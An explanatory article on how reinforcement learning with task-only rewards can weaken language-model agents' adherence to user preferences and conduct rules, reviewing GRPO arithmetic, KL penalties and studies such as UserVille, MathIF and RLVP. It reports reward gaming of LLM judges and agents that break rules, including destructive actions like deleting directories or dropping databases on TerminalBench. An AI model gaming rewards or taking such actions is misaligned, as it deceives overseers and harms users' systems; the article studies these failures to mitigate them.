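# How training an agent only for task success can weaken its adherence to user preferences

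## How an agent is trained by reward, and where a user's preferences enter

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as code search or a web browser. Some agents can also ask the user questions. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Often the score depends only on whether the agent solved the task.

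People who use agents usually want more than task success. They may want one question at a time, or no questions, or questions in Italian. A user preference is a stated wish about how the agent behaves or communicates, and it does not define the task. Preference adherence is the share of sessions in which the agent satisfies the stated preference. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which adherence to one simple preference fell from about 1.0 to about 0.3 during training with a reward that left preferences out.

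### A session with a vague request

A user tells a coding agent that removing a column from a table of time-series data "gives confusing error", and pastes in the error message. According to the message, the software expected "time" as the first column but found "time". The user gives little other information. The agent explores the code but fails to reproduce the error, so it asks the user which sequence of operations caused it. The user answers that they had added a second column, "flux", to the list of required columns and then removed it. With that information, the agent implements the correct fix.

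Sun and colleagues report this session from UserVille, the environment they built for training and testing agents with users who have different preferences. Suppose the user had also wanted every question in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, with curly brackets and labelled fields. This format preference is one of the 20 preferences in UserVille's pool. The agent could have met it by putting the same question between brackets with a label in front, without changing its search or its fix.

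In this session, a language model called a user simulator plays the user. UserVille takes a precise task description from an existing dataset and has a language model rewrite it as a vague one. For the software tasks, this shortens the average description from 193.8 words to 11.4. The simulator keeps the precise version and uses it to respond when the agent calls the ask_user tool.

User simulators make this kind of training practical. Sun and colleagues trained for 200 steps with a batch size of 64, which comes to at least 12,800 sessions, and a small model, GPT-5-Nano, played the user in all of them. They acknowledge that simulated and real users differ in how much effort it takes them to answer a question.

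### Preferences and task requirements

The same instruction can be a requirement or a preference, depending on what it applies to. If a user asks for a function that returns JSON, the format is part of the task, because another program will read the output and a function that returns plain text will fail its tests. If the user wants the agent to ask its questions in JSON, the format is a preference, because no test of the finished code depends on it. A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether violating the instruction would, by itself, change how the finished work is judged.

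Some preferences sit close to the line. One simulated user in UserVille answers only multiple-choice questions and replies "I don't know" to anything else. An agent that ignores this wish gets no information, and may fail the task for lack of it. A reward for solving the task could therefore encourage the agent to respect the preference, though only indirectly. The description of the JSON preference contains no such refusal, so an agent that asks in plain text should get its answer all the same. (This is an inference from how Sun and colleagues word the two preferences. They do not report a test of it.)

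### Policy, rollout and reward

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action in a given situation. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) points out that a language model is already a policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training changes the model's parameters, which changes these probabilities.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training. For the agent above, it contains the model's reasoning, its tool calls, its question to the user, the replies it receives and the final fix. The algorithm that Sun and colleagues use trains the model only on the tokens it wrote. Tool output and the simulator's answers serve as context.

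A reward is a number that scores a rollout. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rewards for single steps from an outcome reward, which arrives only at the end and covers the whole rollout. It also separates two sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's comparisons between answers, and this model then scores the rollouts. When a program can check correctness, developers can use a verifiable reward instead. In the simplest case, this is 1 if the answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

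*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training with verifiable rewards, lists their low cost and consistent scoring as advantages. It adds that they are hard to game if the program checks what the developer wants. That condition matters in the session above, where unit tests check the repaired code but not the form of the questions, which a user may also care about. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) makes the related point that a single verdict of correct or incorrect is too coarse for answers that meet some requirements and miss others.

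A task-only reward is a training reward that depends only on whether, or how well, the agent completed the task. It can include partial credit. In UserVille's main software task, for example, the agent has to name the functions that need editing, and Sun and colleagues score its answer with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops when the agent misses a function or lists a wrong one. A preference reward is a separate reward or penalty for following or violating a user preference.

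### How a preference is checked

To give a preference reward, the developer needs a way to check whether the agent complied. For some preferences, a short program is enough. If the user wants no questions, the program counts the agent's questions and applies a penalty if there are any. IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark that *Tulu 3* (2024) uses, also relies on program checks, and every instruction in it comes with constraints that code can verify.

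Other preferences, such as whether a question "shows prior effort and identifies a real blocker", require judgement because a program can't check them by counting. For these, UserVille uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores behaviour against a written criterion. The judge is the user simulator with a different prompt.

Sun and colleagues assign 6 of their 20 preferences to rules and 14 to the judge. Two of the six have no criterion, because one describes a user with no particular wishes and the other describes a user who can handle technical questions. They assign the JSON preference to the judge, although a program could have tested whether a question is valid JSON.

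A judge can make mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit them during training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports severe reward gaming when the training reward came from judges that do not reason before scoring. Reward gaming means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The policies scored well with the judge used in training, but a stronger judge did not confirm those scores.

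### Group-relative policy optimisation

A reward of 1 means little until there is something to compare it with. On an easy task nearly every rollout earns it, and on a hard one hardly any do. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed that second model and compared rollouts with each other. Their method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works as follows:

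1. The current model produces a group of rollouts for the same prompt.
2. The reward function scores each rollout.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It then changes the model's parameters so that rollouts with a positive result become more likely and rollouts with a negative result become less likely.

The number from the third step is the group-relative advantage. For rollout *i* with reward rᵢ:

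Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question. Groups in UserVille contain only 8 rollouts, because each rollout is a long session with tools and a user.

If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the formula sets every advantage to zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Wang and colleagues describe this as a known degenerate case, and several newer methods discard such groups.

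The advantage is also calculated for the whole rollout, so every token in it gets the same value. The bracket that opens a JSON question, for example, gets the same credit as each token in the line of code that fixes the bug.

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages of rare results. If one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses this as a bias towards questions on which the rollouts mostly agree. Some variants leave the division out for that reason, but they then give less weight to hard questions with only a few correct answers.

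### Example: four rollouts, two solved

In the bug report example, the prompt states the JSON preference and the reward depends only on task success. The model produces four rollouts. Two solve the task and two fail, and in each pair one rollout asks its question in JSON and the other asks in plain text.

| Rollout | Task | Question | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | JSON | 1 | +1 |
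| B | solved | plain text | 1 | +1 |
| C | failed | JSON | 0 | −1 |
| D | failed | plain text | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out at +1, +1, −1 and −1. (This follows the formula in Wang and colleagues, which divides by the number of rollouts when it computes the standard deviation. Software that divides by one less would give about 0.87 in place of 1. The pattern is the same.)

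Rollouts A and B receive the same advantage, although only A followed the user's preference. Likewise, C and D receive the same advantage, although only C followed it. A's advantage reinforces the JSON format and C's discourages it equally, so the two add up to zero and the agent gets no net reinforcement for following the preference.

The preference was in the prompt for all four rollouts, but it did not affect their rewards, and GRPO computes its advantages from the rewards alone. A developer who wants the preference to count in training has to change the rewards, for instance by lowering those of B and D.

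### The KL penalty

Reward is not always the only term in the training objective. Many recipes add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The model then maximises

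average reward − β × KL(current model, reference model)

where β sets the price of moving away. Shao and colleagues set it to 0.04.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, the reference model encodes fluency, instruction-following and a general sense of which responses are reasonable. If the model starts with a habit of respecting format requests, the penalty also discourages it from departing from that habit.

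The mathematics allows a more exact statement. For a given prompt, the best possible policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference model) × exp(reward / β)

Two responses with the same reward get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces rollouts like A nineteen times as often as rollouts like B. Both earn a reward of 1, so the ideal policy under the penalty keeps the ratio at nineteen to one. If β is zero, there is no penalty, and any split between A and B scores equally well.

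Real training only approximates the ideal policy, and the KL penalty does not repair a faulty reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 and found similar gaming of a non-reasoning judge at each. The reward in that experiment favoured the wrong behaviour, so the result does not settle how much the penalty would help when a reward ignores a preference.

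The KL penalty is optional, and Wang and colleagues list several recent recipes that omit it, including DAPO, Dr. GRPO, Magistral and OLMo 3. The training objective in UserVille has no KL term either. It limits the size of each update by clipping, which caps how much credit the algorithm gives for changing a token's probability in one update. But clipping measures change from the version of the model that produced the latest batch of rollouts, and that version is replaced as training proceeds. Many small updates can therefore add up to a large change from the starting model, and nothing in the objective penalizes it.

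## Mathematics training and simple written constraints

The agent whose JSON adherence fell to about 0.3 worked with tools and a simulated user over a long session. Other researchers have looked for the same effect in a simpler setting. They train a language model on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers, and then give it prompts with an extra instruction, such as "refrain from the use of any commas". A program checks whether each response complies.

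Each of these models reads a prompt and writes a single response, without using tools or asking anyone questions. The results therefore apply to format preferences, but not to preferences that arise only in conversation, such as asking one question at a time. A ban on commas doesn't change the correct answer to a math problem, just as writing a question in JSON doesn't change the bug fix. In both cases, the reward depends only on the task.

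In the earlier example with four rollouts, the training prompt stated the preference, so the model could violate it repeatedly without penalty. The mathematics training sets below instead consist of ordinary problems without such instructions. Any drop in compliance would therefore be a side effect of how training changes the model's writing in general.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes an early form of the effect. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO on mathematics, coding and logic problems. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between a pair of tags. The language of the reasoning did not affect the reward. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese within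 one chain of thought, the working it writes before the answer.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language-consistency reward, which is the proportion of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. A chain of 200 words with 30 in the wrong language would score 0.85. The company added this score directly to the rest of the reward.

DeepSeek-AI tested the effect of the extra reward by training a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. The company accepted the lower coding scores because the output was easier to read.

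This is one comparison on one small model. Its aim was also general (readable reasoning in a single language), whereas a user preference comes from the person in the session. But the two runs differ only in the extra reward, so the comparison is more informative than the language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero alone.

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with only a weak KL penalty. Its weight was 0.001, compared with the 0.04 that Shao and colleagues used, and DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Once a policy has begun to mix languages, a reference copied from it mixes them too, so the penalty no longer pulls the model back towards its original behaviour.

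### The MathIF benchmark

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models built for mathematical reasoning follow written constraints. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 problems, ranging from primary-school word problems to competition questions. A third of the problems have one constraint, a third have two, and a third have three.

There are 15 types of constraint. Some limit the response's length or require particular words. Others require a given language, forbid commas or capital letters, or specify how the response begins and ends. In one example, the model must end its response with the exact phrase "Any other questions?". A Python program can check every constraint, so the scores do not depend on an LLM judge.

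Fu and colleagues report two scores. Strict compliance, which they call hard accuracy, is the share of responses that satisfy every constraint in the prompt. Soft accuracy gives partial credit. A response that satisfies two of three constraints scores 0 on strict compliance and 0.67 on soft accuracy.

The researchers first tested 23 existing models. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 50.71% on strict compliance. The models all date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current systems. Comparing them also cannot isolate the effect of training, because the models come from different developers and learned from different data.

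Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 90.38 on IFEval, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek-AI built from it scored 78.74. However, the reasoning model learned by imitating written solutions (supervised fine-tuning), without any reward for correct answers.

Fu and colleagues also see a trade-off in the individual responses. In the four models they examined, responses that were both correct and compliant were rarer than responses that were only correct or only compliant. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same pattern can appear without any trade-off. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the four, solved 32.14% of the problems and complied on 27.86%. If correctness and compliance were independent, about 9% of its responses would be both correct and compliant, 23% only correct and 19% only compliant.

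### Training runs with a reward for correct answers

In controlled runs, Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. One version of the training rewarded only the outcome, while another added 0.1 to the reward when the model included the tags that mark off its reasoning. The mathematics score is an average over five benchmarks.

| Starting model | Score | Before training | Outcome reward only | With tag reward |
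|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | strict compliance | 10.00 | 9.52 | 10.95 |
| | mathematics | 1.21 | 14.58 | 11.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | strict compliance | 15.95 | 10.48 | 14.52 |
| | mathematics | 13.59 | 28.39 | 24.80 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | strict compliance | 9.28 | 8.33 | 7.62 |
| | mathematics | 18.91 | 24.88 | 23.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | strict compliance | 9.76 | 7.85 | 7.86 |
| | mathematics | 20.68 | 32.61 | 32.66 |

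Outcome-only training lowered strict compliance in all four models while mathematics scores improved. Only Qwen2.5-7B fell by a large amount, from 15.95% (67 of 420 problems) to 10.48% (44 problems). The other three models complied on two to eight fewer problems each.

With so few successes, chance matters. When compliance is near 10%, two scores on 420 responses typically differ by about 2 points through sampling alone, even if the underlying rates are equal. Differences of one or two points in the table are therefore within sampling error. The fall in Qwen2.5-7B is about 2.3 times the typical chance difference for its scores, so chance is an unlikely explanation for it, though not an impossible one. (These estimates treat the responses as independent. The scores correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests one response per problem.)

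The small tag reward brought Qwen2.5-7B back up to 14.52. This was not a preference reward, since it was given for the reasoning tags and had no connection with the constraints in MathIF. The run also gained less in mathematics, 24.80 against 28.39 without the tag reward. Compliance may have been higher because training changed this model less, or because the tags separate the reasoning from the final answer, which may make the answer easier to control. The difference in compliance between the two runs is 17 problems, about 1.8 times the typical chance difference. The tag reward made almost no difference to the two Qwen2.5-Math models.

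Imitation lowered compliance at least as much as reinforcement learning did. Fu and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model to copy long solutions from a stronger model, with no reinforcement learning, and strict compliance fell from 15.95 to 7.86. A shift towards long mathematical reasoning can therefore lower compliance without any reward, which limits what the reinforcement learning experiment shows about task-only rewards.

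Second, the starting models followed constraints poorly. None of the four is an Instruct version, which developers train to follow requests. A fall from 16% to 10% in such a model differs from the JSON case, where the model lost a habit it had shown in nearly every session.

### Response length and reminders

Fu and colleagues suspected that long reasoning was part of the cause, because it puts more text between the user's instruction and the final answer. They tested this in several ways.

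The simplest method was to sort existing responses by length. In three models, compliance was lower when the reasoning was longer. But sorting by length cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, because harder problems also produce longer reasoning and compliance depends strongly on difficulty. Qwen3-32B, for example, satisfied all constraints on 73.33% of the primary-school problems and 18.33% of the AIME problems.

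A second test kept the problems the same. Each time the model tried to end its reasoning, the researchers appended "Wait", which made it continue. Soft accuracy fell steadily as they increased the number of interruptions from two to eight. This test used one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and only the primary-school problems.

In the third test, the researchers changed the training. They continued to train the same small model with an outcome-only reward, and gave no reward to responses over a maximum length.

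| Maximum response length in training | Strict compliance | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| no further training | 17.14 | 36.13 |
| 1k tokens | 19.05 | 28.73 |
| 2k tokens | 16.43 | 36.32 |
| 4k tokens | 16.91 | 40.03 |
| 8k tokens | 14.29 | 39.82 |

Compliance was highest with the shortest limit and lowest with the longest, but even the fall from 17.14 to 14.29 amounts to only 12 problems. The steps in between are too small to interpret, and compliance was slightly higher at 4k than at 2k. Still, the runs suggest that an outcome-only reward does not have a fixed effect on compliance. All four runs rewarded only correct answers, yet in the run with the shortest responses, compliance rose slightly while mathematics performance got worse.

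The last test involved no training. The researchers repeated the constraint after the model had finished reasoning, just before its final answer. In Qwen3-32B, strict compliance rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, a gain of 65 problems, which is far beyond sampling error. The share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%, a loss of 26 problems, which is close to the most that chance could produce.

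The trade-off was worse in two smaller models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained about 4.5 points of strict compliance but lost more than 9 points of correctness. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B gained less than one point on the soft score, and its correctness dropped from 51.90 to 30.00.

When the instruction was placed closer to where the model wrote its answer, Qwen3-32B satisfied many constraints it had been violating. A low compliance score therefore does not prove that a model has lost the ability to comply. But this test compares two prompts on an already trained model, so it cannot show whether training caused the original failures.

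### Average success and success in 32 tries

In a later study, *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. Before and after training, they sampled 32 responses from each model to each of the 541 prompts in IFEval.

They report two measures, pass@1 and best@32. Pass@1 is the average share of responses that satisfy all constraints in the prompt, and it estimates what a user who asks once can expect. Best@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 responses succeeds.

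The two can move in opposite directions. Take an invented case with four prompts and four responses to each:

| Constraint in the prompt | Successes before training | Successes after training |
|---|---|---|
| no commas | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| all lowercase | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| three bullet points | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| fixed closing phrase | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Before training, 8 of the 16 responses succeed, or 50%. After training, 10 succeed, or 62.5%. But the share of prompts with at least one successful response falls from 100% to 75%, because the model now fails in all four tries to write a response without commas.

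Wei and colleagues found this pattern in both models. On IFEval, mathematics training raised the average success of Qwen3-8B-Base by 6.5 percentage points but cut the share of prompts with at least one success by 9.8 points, or about 53 prompts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average success rose by 7.9 points and the share fell by 11.4. On IFBench, a second benchmark with less familiar constraints, average success also rose and the share also fell, but by smaller amounts.

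Fewer prompts had mixed results after training. Some moved to 32 successes and others to none. This is what one would expect if training made the model's responses to a given prompt more alike. A prompt that used to produce varied responses now produces 32 similar ones, and they all tend to pass or fail together. (Wei and colleagues report the shift between groups. The explanation by similarity is an inference.)

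Preference adherence, as a share of sessions, corresponds to the first measure, on which mathematics training improved IFEval compliance. The loss appears only under repeated sampling. It matters most to a developer who wants to train for compliance afterwards, because GRPO provides no training signal on a prompt when every rollout violates the constraint. Wei and colleagues call the successful responses that remain likely enough to sample "effective rewardable support", and the change in it "support reshaping".

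Each training setting had only one run, with a fixed random seed. Sampling 32 responses per prompt makes each trained model's scores fairly precise, but it does not show how much the scores would differ after a second training run. The same pattern appears in all four comparisons, across two models and two benchmarks, which a single unlucky run would be less likely to produce.

### Two results on the same benchmark

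Wei and colleagues also tested their approach on MathIF. They kept 290 of the 420 problems and sampled 16 responses to each. For this test, they used a separate set of trained versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, including one trained on mathematics and another trained on written constraints alone.

| Training | Correct answer | All constraints satisfied | Both in the same response |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
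| mathematics | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% |
| constraints | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% |

In the later study, mathematics training barely changed compliance, whereas Fu and colleagues had found a fall from 15.95 to 10.48 in Qwen2.5-7B. The studies differ in starting model, training problems, sampling method and choice of test problems, so they do not directly contradict each other. But the later result makes it hard to treat a loss of compliance as a general consequence of rewarding correct answers.

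The last column of the table, the share of answers that are both correct and compliant, bears on the trade-off. If correctness and compliance were unrelated, this share would equal the product of their separate rates, and for two of the models it roughly does. For the model trained on mathematics, the product is 11.9% (47.2% times 25.3%) and the observed share is 11.8%. For the untrained model, the product is 9.0% and the observed share is 9.4%. Only the model trained on constraints falls somewhat short, with 14.8% against an expected 16.2%. These calculations use averages, and easy problems may raise both rates at once and hide some conflict within individual problems.

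A second joint test used the benchmark from *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which measures whether models follow instructions in their reasoning rather than in their final answers. Wei and colleagues again found that compliance changed little after mathematics training, from 23.9% to 23.5%, while correct answers rose from 46.7% to 52.2%.

Mathematics training raised the share of correct responses on MathIF by 11.3 points, but the share that were correct and also followed the written constraints rose by only 2.4 points.

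### Changes at the first token

Wei and colleagues then looked at where in a response the trained models differed from the starting model. They fed responses written by the starting model to each trained model token by token, and at every position they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when the models have no candidate tokens in common.

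The difference was largest at the first generated token for both models, both kinds of training and all three benchmarks in the analysis. For Qwen3-8B-Base after mathematics training, the average divergence on IFEval prompts was 0.139 at the first token, 0.032 over the next three tokens and 0.0015 in the long middle part of the response.

Training mostly reordered options that the starting model already rated as likely. At the positions with the largest differences, between 89% and 99% of the trained models' top choices were among the starting model's top three. The exceptions include some important opening words. On AIME problems, constraint training made "Answer" the most likely first word, although the starting models had given it very low probability. After mathematics training, the most likely first word was "Alright" or "To", which typically leads into a step-by-step solution.

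To test whether the opening affects what follows, the researchers changed only the opening, forcing the constraint-trained models to begin either as the starting model would or with a step-by-step phrase. On both sets of mathematics problems tested, the models then solved more problems at least once in 32 tries. Forcing the opposite kind of opening on the starting models hurt Qwen3-8B-Base but had a neutral or positive effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The opening can therefore affect mathematics performance, though the effect varies by model.

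This intervention was not tested on written constraints, so it remains unclear whether a changed opening explains the loss on IFEval. The explanation is plausible for some constraints, such as a requirement to put the whole response in quotation marks, because the first token determines whether the model can comply. But a ban on commas applies throughout the response, so the first token does not determine compliance.

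### Rewarding only the constraints

Wei and colleagues also tested whether rewarding compliance in turn affects mathematics performance. They trained the same starting models on prompts with up to five written constraints and rewarded a response only if it satisfied all of them.

Training on written constraints reduced mathematical performance more clearly than training on mathematics had reduced compliance. In a fixed set, the share of problems that Qwen3-8B-Base never solved in repeated attempts rose from 20.3% to 64.1%. On AIME problems, the chance of at least one success fell for every number of tries from 4 to 32. Fewer responses opened with step-by-step reasoning, and by the end most began with an answer.

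The researchers then continued training on mathematics to see whether the model would recover. In 20 steps, the share of problems without any correct solution fell from 65.6% to 50.8%, and the share that the model always solved rose to 47.7%. But the share with both correct and incorrect rollouts shrank from 33.6% to 1.6%. GRPO can learn only from this last group, so although the model had improved, almost no problems were left that could improve it further. The result covers a short stretch of one training path and does not show that the loss was permanent.

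A small amount of preparation delayed the damage but did not prevent it. Before constraint training, the researchers trained the model on 50 correct solutions that opened step by step. At step 70 of constraint training, only 3.3% of its AIME responses began with a direct answer, but by step 100 all of them did. Stronger preparation with the same solutions did not make the effect last longer. The constraint reward did not depend on how the model opened a mathematics solution, so it did not reinforce the step-by-step openings.

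Constraint training does not always harm mathematical performance, however. *Soft-SVeRL* reports a run in which Command R7B, a language model from Cohere, trained only on instruction-following prompts and gained 2.0 to 2.6 points on MATH500 and 3.7 to 4.3 points on AIME 2024. These gains are small, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so four points is little more than one extra solution. In that run, a language model scored responses against a checklist and the reward gave partial credit, whereas Wei and colleagues used an all-or-nothing program check. The starting models also differed, so the comparison does not show which factor explains the different results.

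### A KL penalty in the second stage

Developers often train a model in stages, each with a different reward, and hope it keeps what it learned earlier. Wei and colleagues trained a model on mathematics first and then on constraints. Without a KL penalty, the second stage raised success on both constraint benchmarks, but mathematics performance dropped sharply. The earlier loss in best@32 had therefore not prevented the model from learning to follow constraints.

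They repeated the second stage with penalty weights of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The two weaker penalties only delayed the decline in mathematics performance. At 0.12 the model kept most of that performance but gained the least on the constraints. No weight they tried both preserved mathematics performance and matched the constraint gains of the run without a penalty.

One likely reason is that the penalty is a blunt instrument. GRPO computes it on the prompts used in training, which in this stage were prompts with constraints. There it also discourages the changes that make the model comply, and it protects mathematics only indirectly. (This follows from the GRPO objective. Wei and colleagues report the trade-off without testing this explanation.)

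The roles are reversed for an agent with a task-only reward, since the developer trains for the task and hopes to preserve adherence to preferences. The sweep did not test that direction, but it does show that a penalty strong enough to protect an unrewarded behaviour can reduce the gain in the rewarded one. It also shows that a penalty weight of 0.04 was too low to prevent the decline in this experiment.

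## Rules that do not affect the outcome: the RLVP experiments

Unlike the models trained on mathematics, the agents in *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) could break rules at every step of their training. Li and Shi had in mind phone agents, which might settle a billing dispute by calling outside business hours or by calling a person who has asked for no more calls. The dispute would still count as settled, so a reward for settling it does not depend on whether the agent followed such rules.

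### Outcome-neutral rules

An outcome-neutral rule is a rule on the agent's conduct whose violation does not change whether the task counts as solved. Li and Shi built system-administration and customer-service tasks around three of them:

- check a precondition before acting
- do not repeat a request straight after a refusal
- read something, such as a file, before changing it

A preference for questions in JSON also fits this definition. But Li and Shi do not say whether the prompts in these tasks stated the rules. If the prompts did not, an agent that broke a rule was not ignoring an instruction, and the experiment is weaker evidence about preference adherence.

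*Gradient Coupling* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, has a formula that shows why the outcome matters. Suppose a model takes a certain action with probability q, and the action adds r to the risk of failing the task. The expected advantage of the action under GRPO is then

q × r × (q − 1)

If q is 0.5 and r is 0.2, this equals −0.05, and training discourages the action. Breaking an outcome-neutral rule adds no risk, so r is zero and the expected advantage is zero, however often the agent does it. If breaking the rule makes success more likely, r is negative and the result is positive, so training encourages the violation. (*Gradient Coupling* covers only actions that add risk. The last case follows from the same algebra.)

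Li and Shi define their rules as outcome-neutral, but they also write that violations often increase apparent success, so they do not always distinguish these two cases.

### A penalty on the offending action

RLVP keeps the outcome reward and adds a second signal for the agent's conduct:

1. A rule engine inspects each action. It is an ordinary program, and its verdict depends only on the action and the state of the environment just before it.
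2. If the action breaks a rule, the engine attaches a penalty to the tokens of that action.
3. If the action fulfils an open obligation, such as a required check, the engine attaches a credit to its tokens.
4. At the end, the outcome reward scores the whole rollout as usual.
5. The algorithm normalises the two signals separately, so that the outcome reward does not swamp the sparser penalties, and then combines them.

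Li and Shi also start training with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour and phase out the penalties and credits once the agent complies reliably.

Suppose an agent finds the right file, overwrites a second file without reading it, and then fixes the bug. In ordinary GRPO, a penalty for the overwriting would also count against the search and the fix, whereas RLVP penalises only the overwriting.

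Some separate evidence suggests that the position of the penalty matters. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to prefer its own compliant rollouts over rollouts that broke a written security policy. Violations occurred in 9.2% of test rollouts when each bad example ended at the forbidden call, and in 16.9% when the same examples ended at a random turn. Each figure comes from one training run, and the confidence interval for the difference reaches zero. The choice of bad examples had a clearer effect. When the bad examples were failed rollouts that broke no rule, the violation rate was 31.9%, not far below the untrained model's 37.2%.

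### Variance within a group

With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO gets no signal when all rollouts in a group fail, which is common early in training on hard tasks, or when all succeed, which is common once the model has nearly mastered the task. Li and Shi describe the effect of a second signal with a standard formula. If the total reward R is the outcome O plus b times a conduct score P, then within a group

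Var(R) = Var(O) + b²Var(P) + 2b·Cov(O,P)

Var is the variance, which measures how much the values differ. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if rollouts with better conduct also tend to succeed more often. When all rollouts have the same outcome, the first and last terms are zero, and any signal must come from differences in conduct.

Take four rollouts that all solve the task, with 0, 1, 2 and 0 violations, and a penalty of 0.1 per violation.

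| Rollout | Violations | Outcome reward | Advantage from outcome alone | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.30 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.51 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.90 |

The outcome reward alone has no variance. Adding the penalty raises the variance to only 0.006875, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales the advantages up to normal size. A penalty of 0.01 would give the same advantages. For a group like this one, a developer can therefore use the formula to check whether there is a signal, but it is a poor measure of the signal's strength.

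The penalty's size does matter when violations help the agent succeed. Suppose two rollouts break a rule once and solve the task, while two others comply and fail. With a penalty of 0.1, the rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, just as they would be without any penalty. The violating rollouts fall behind only if the penalty is larger than 1, the value of solving the task. (Both examples add the penalty to the reward of the whole rollout, which is simpler than what RLVP does.)

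Li and Shi tested the all-fail case on software bugs that were too hard for their agent, an 8-billion-parameter model. The rule engine gave credit for running tests and making checkable edits, and penalised repeated failed commands and untested edits. With the outcome reward alone, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With the rule engine's signal added, it ended at 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other. Li and Shi acknowledge that part of this increase is built in, because the engine gave credit for some of the actions they counted. The penalised actions also became rarer. The agent still fixed essentially none of the bugs.

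### Results on practice tasks and TerminalBench

On the system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the full RLVP recipe, nearly all episodes were free of violations and task success stayed high. Li and Shi report this for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they did not comply by doing less.

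The researchers then used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent runs real shell commands inside a container. The penalty applied to destructive actions, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. They trained Qwen3-4B five times with each reward. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| | Outcome reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
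| Task success | 0.122 ± 0.076 | 0.097 ± 0.060 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The reduction in violations is about eight times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The agents trained with the penalty also did more work per episode, which means they did not reduce violations simply by doing less.

The evidence that success stayed equal is weaker. With five runs that varied this much, the difference of 0.025 has a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 0.10. The penalty may therefore have had no effect on success, or it may have removed most of the agent's few successes. Both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, so the experiment can't show how the penalty would affect an agent that usually succeeds.

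### Whether violations increased during training

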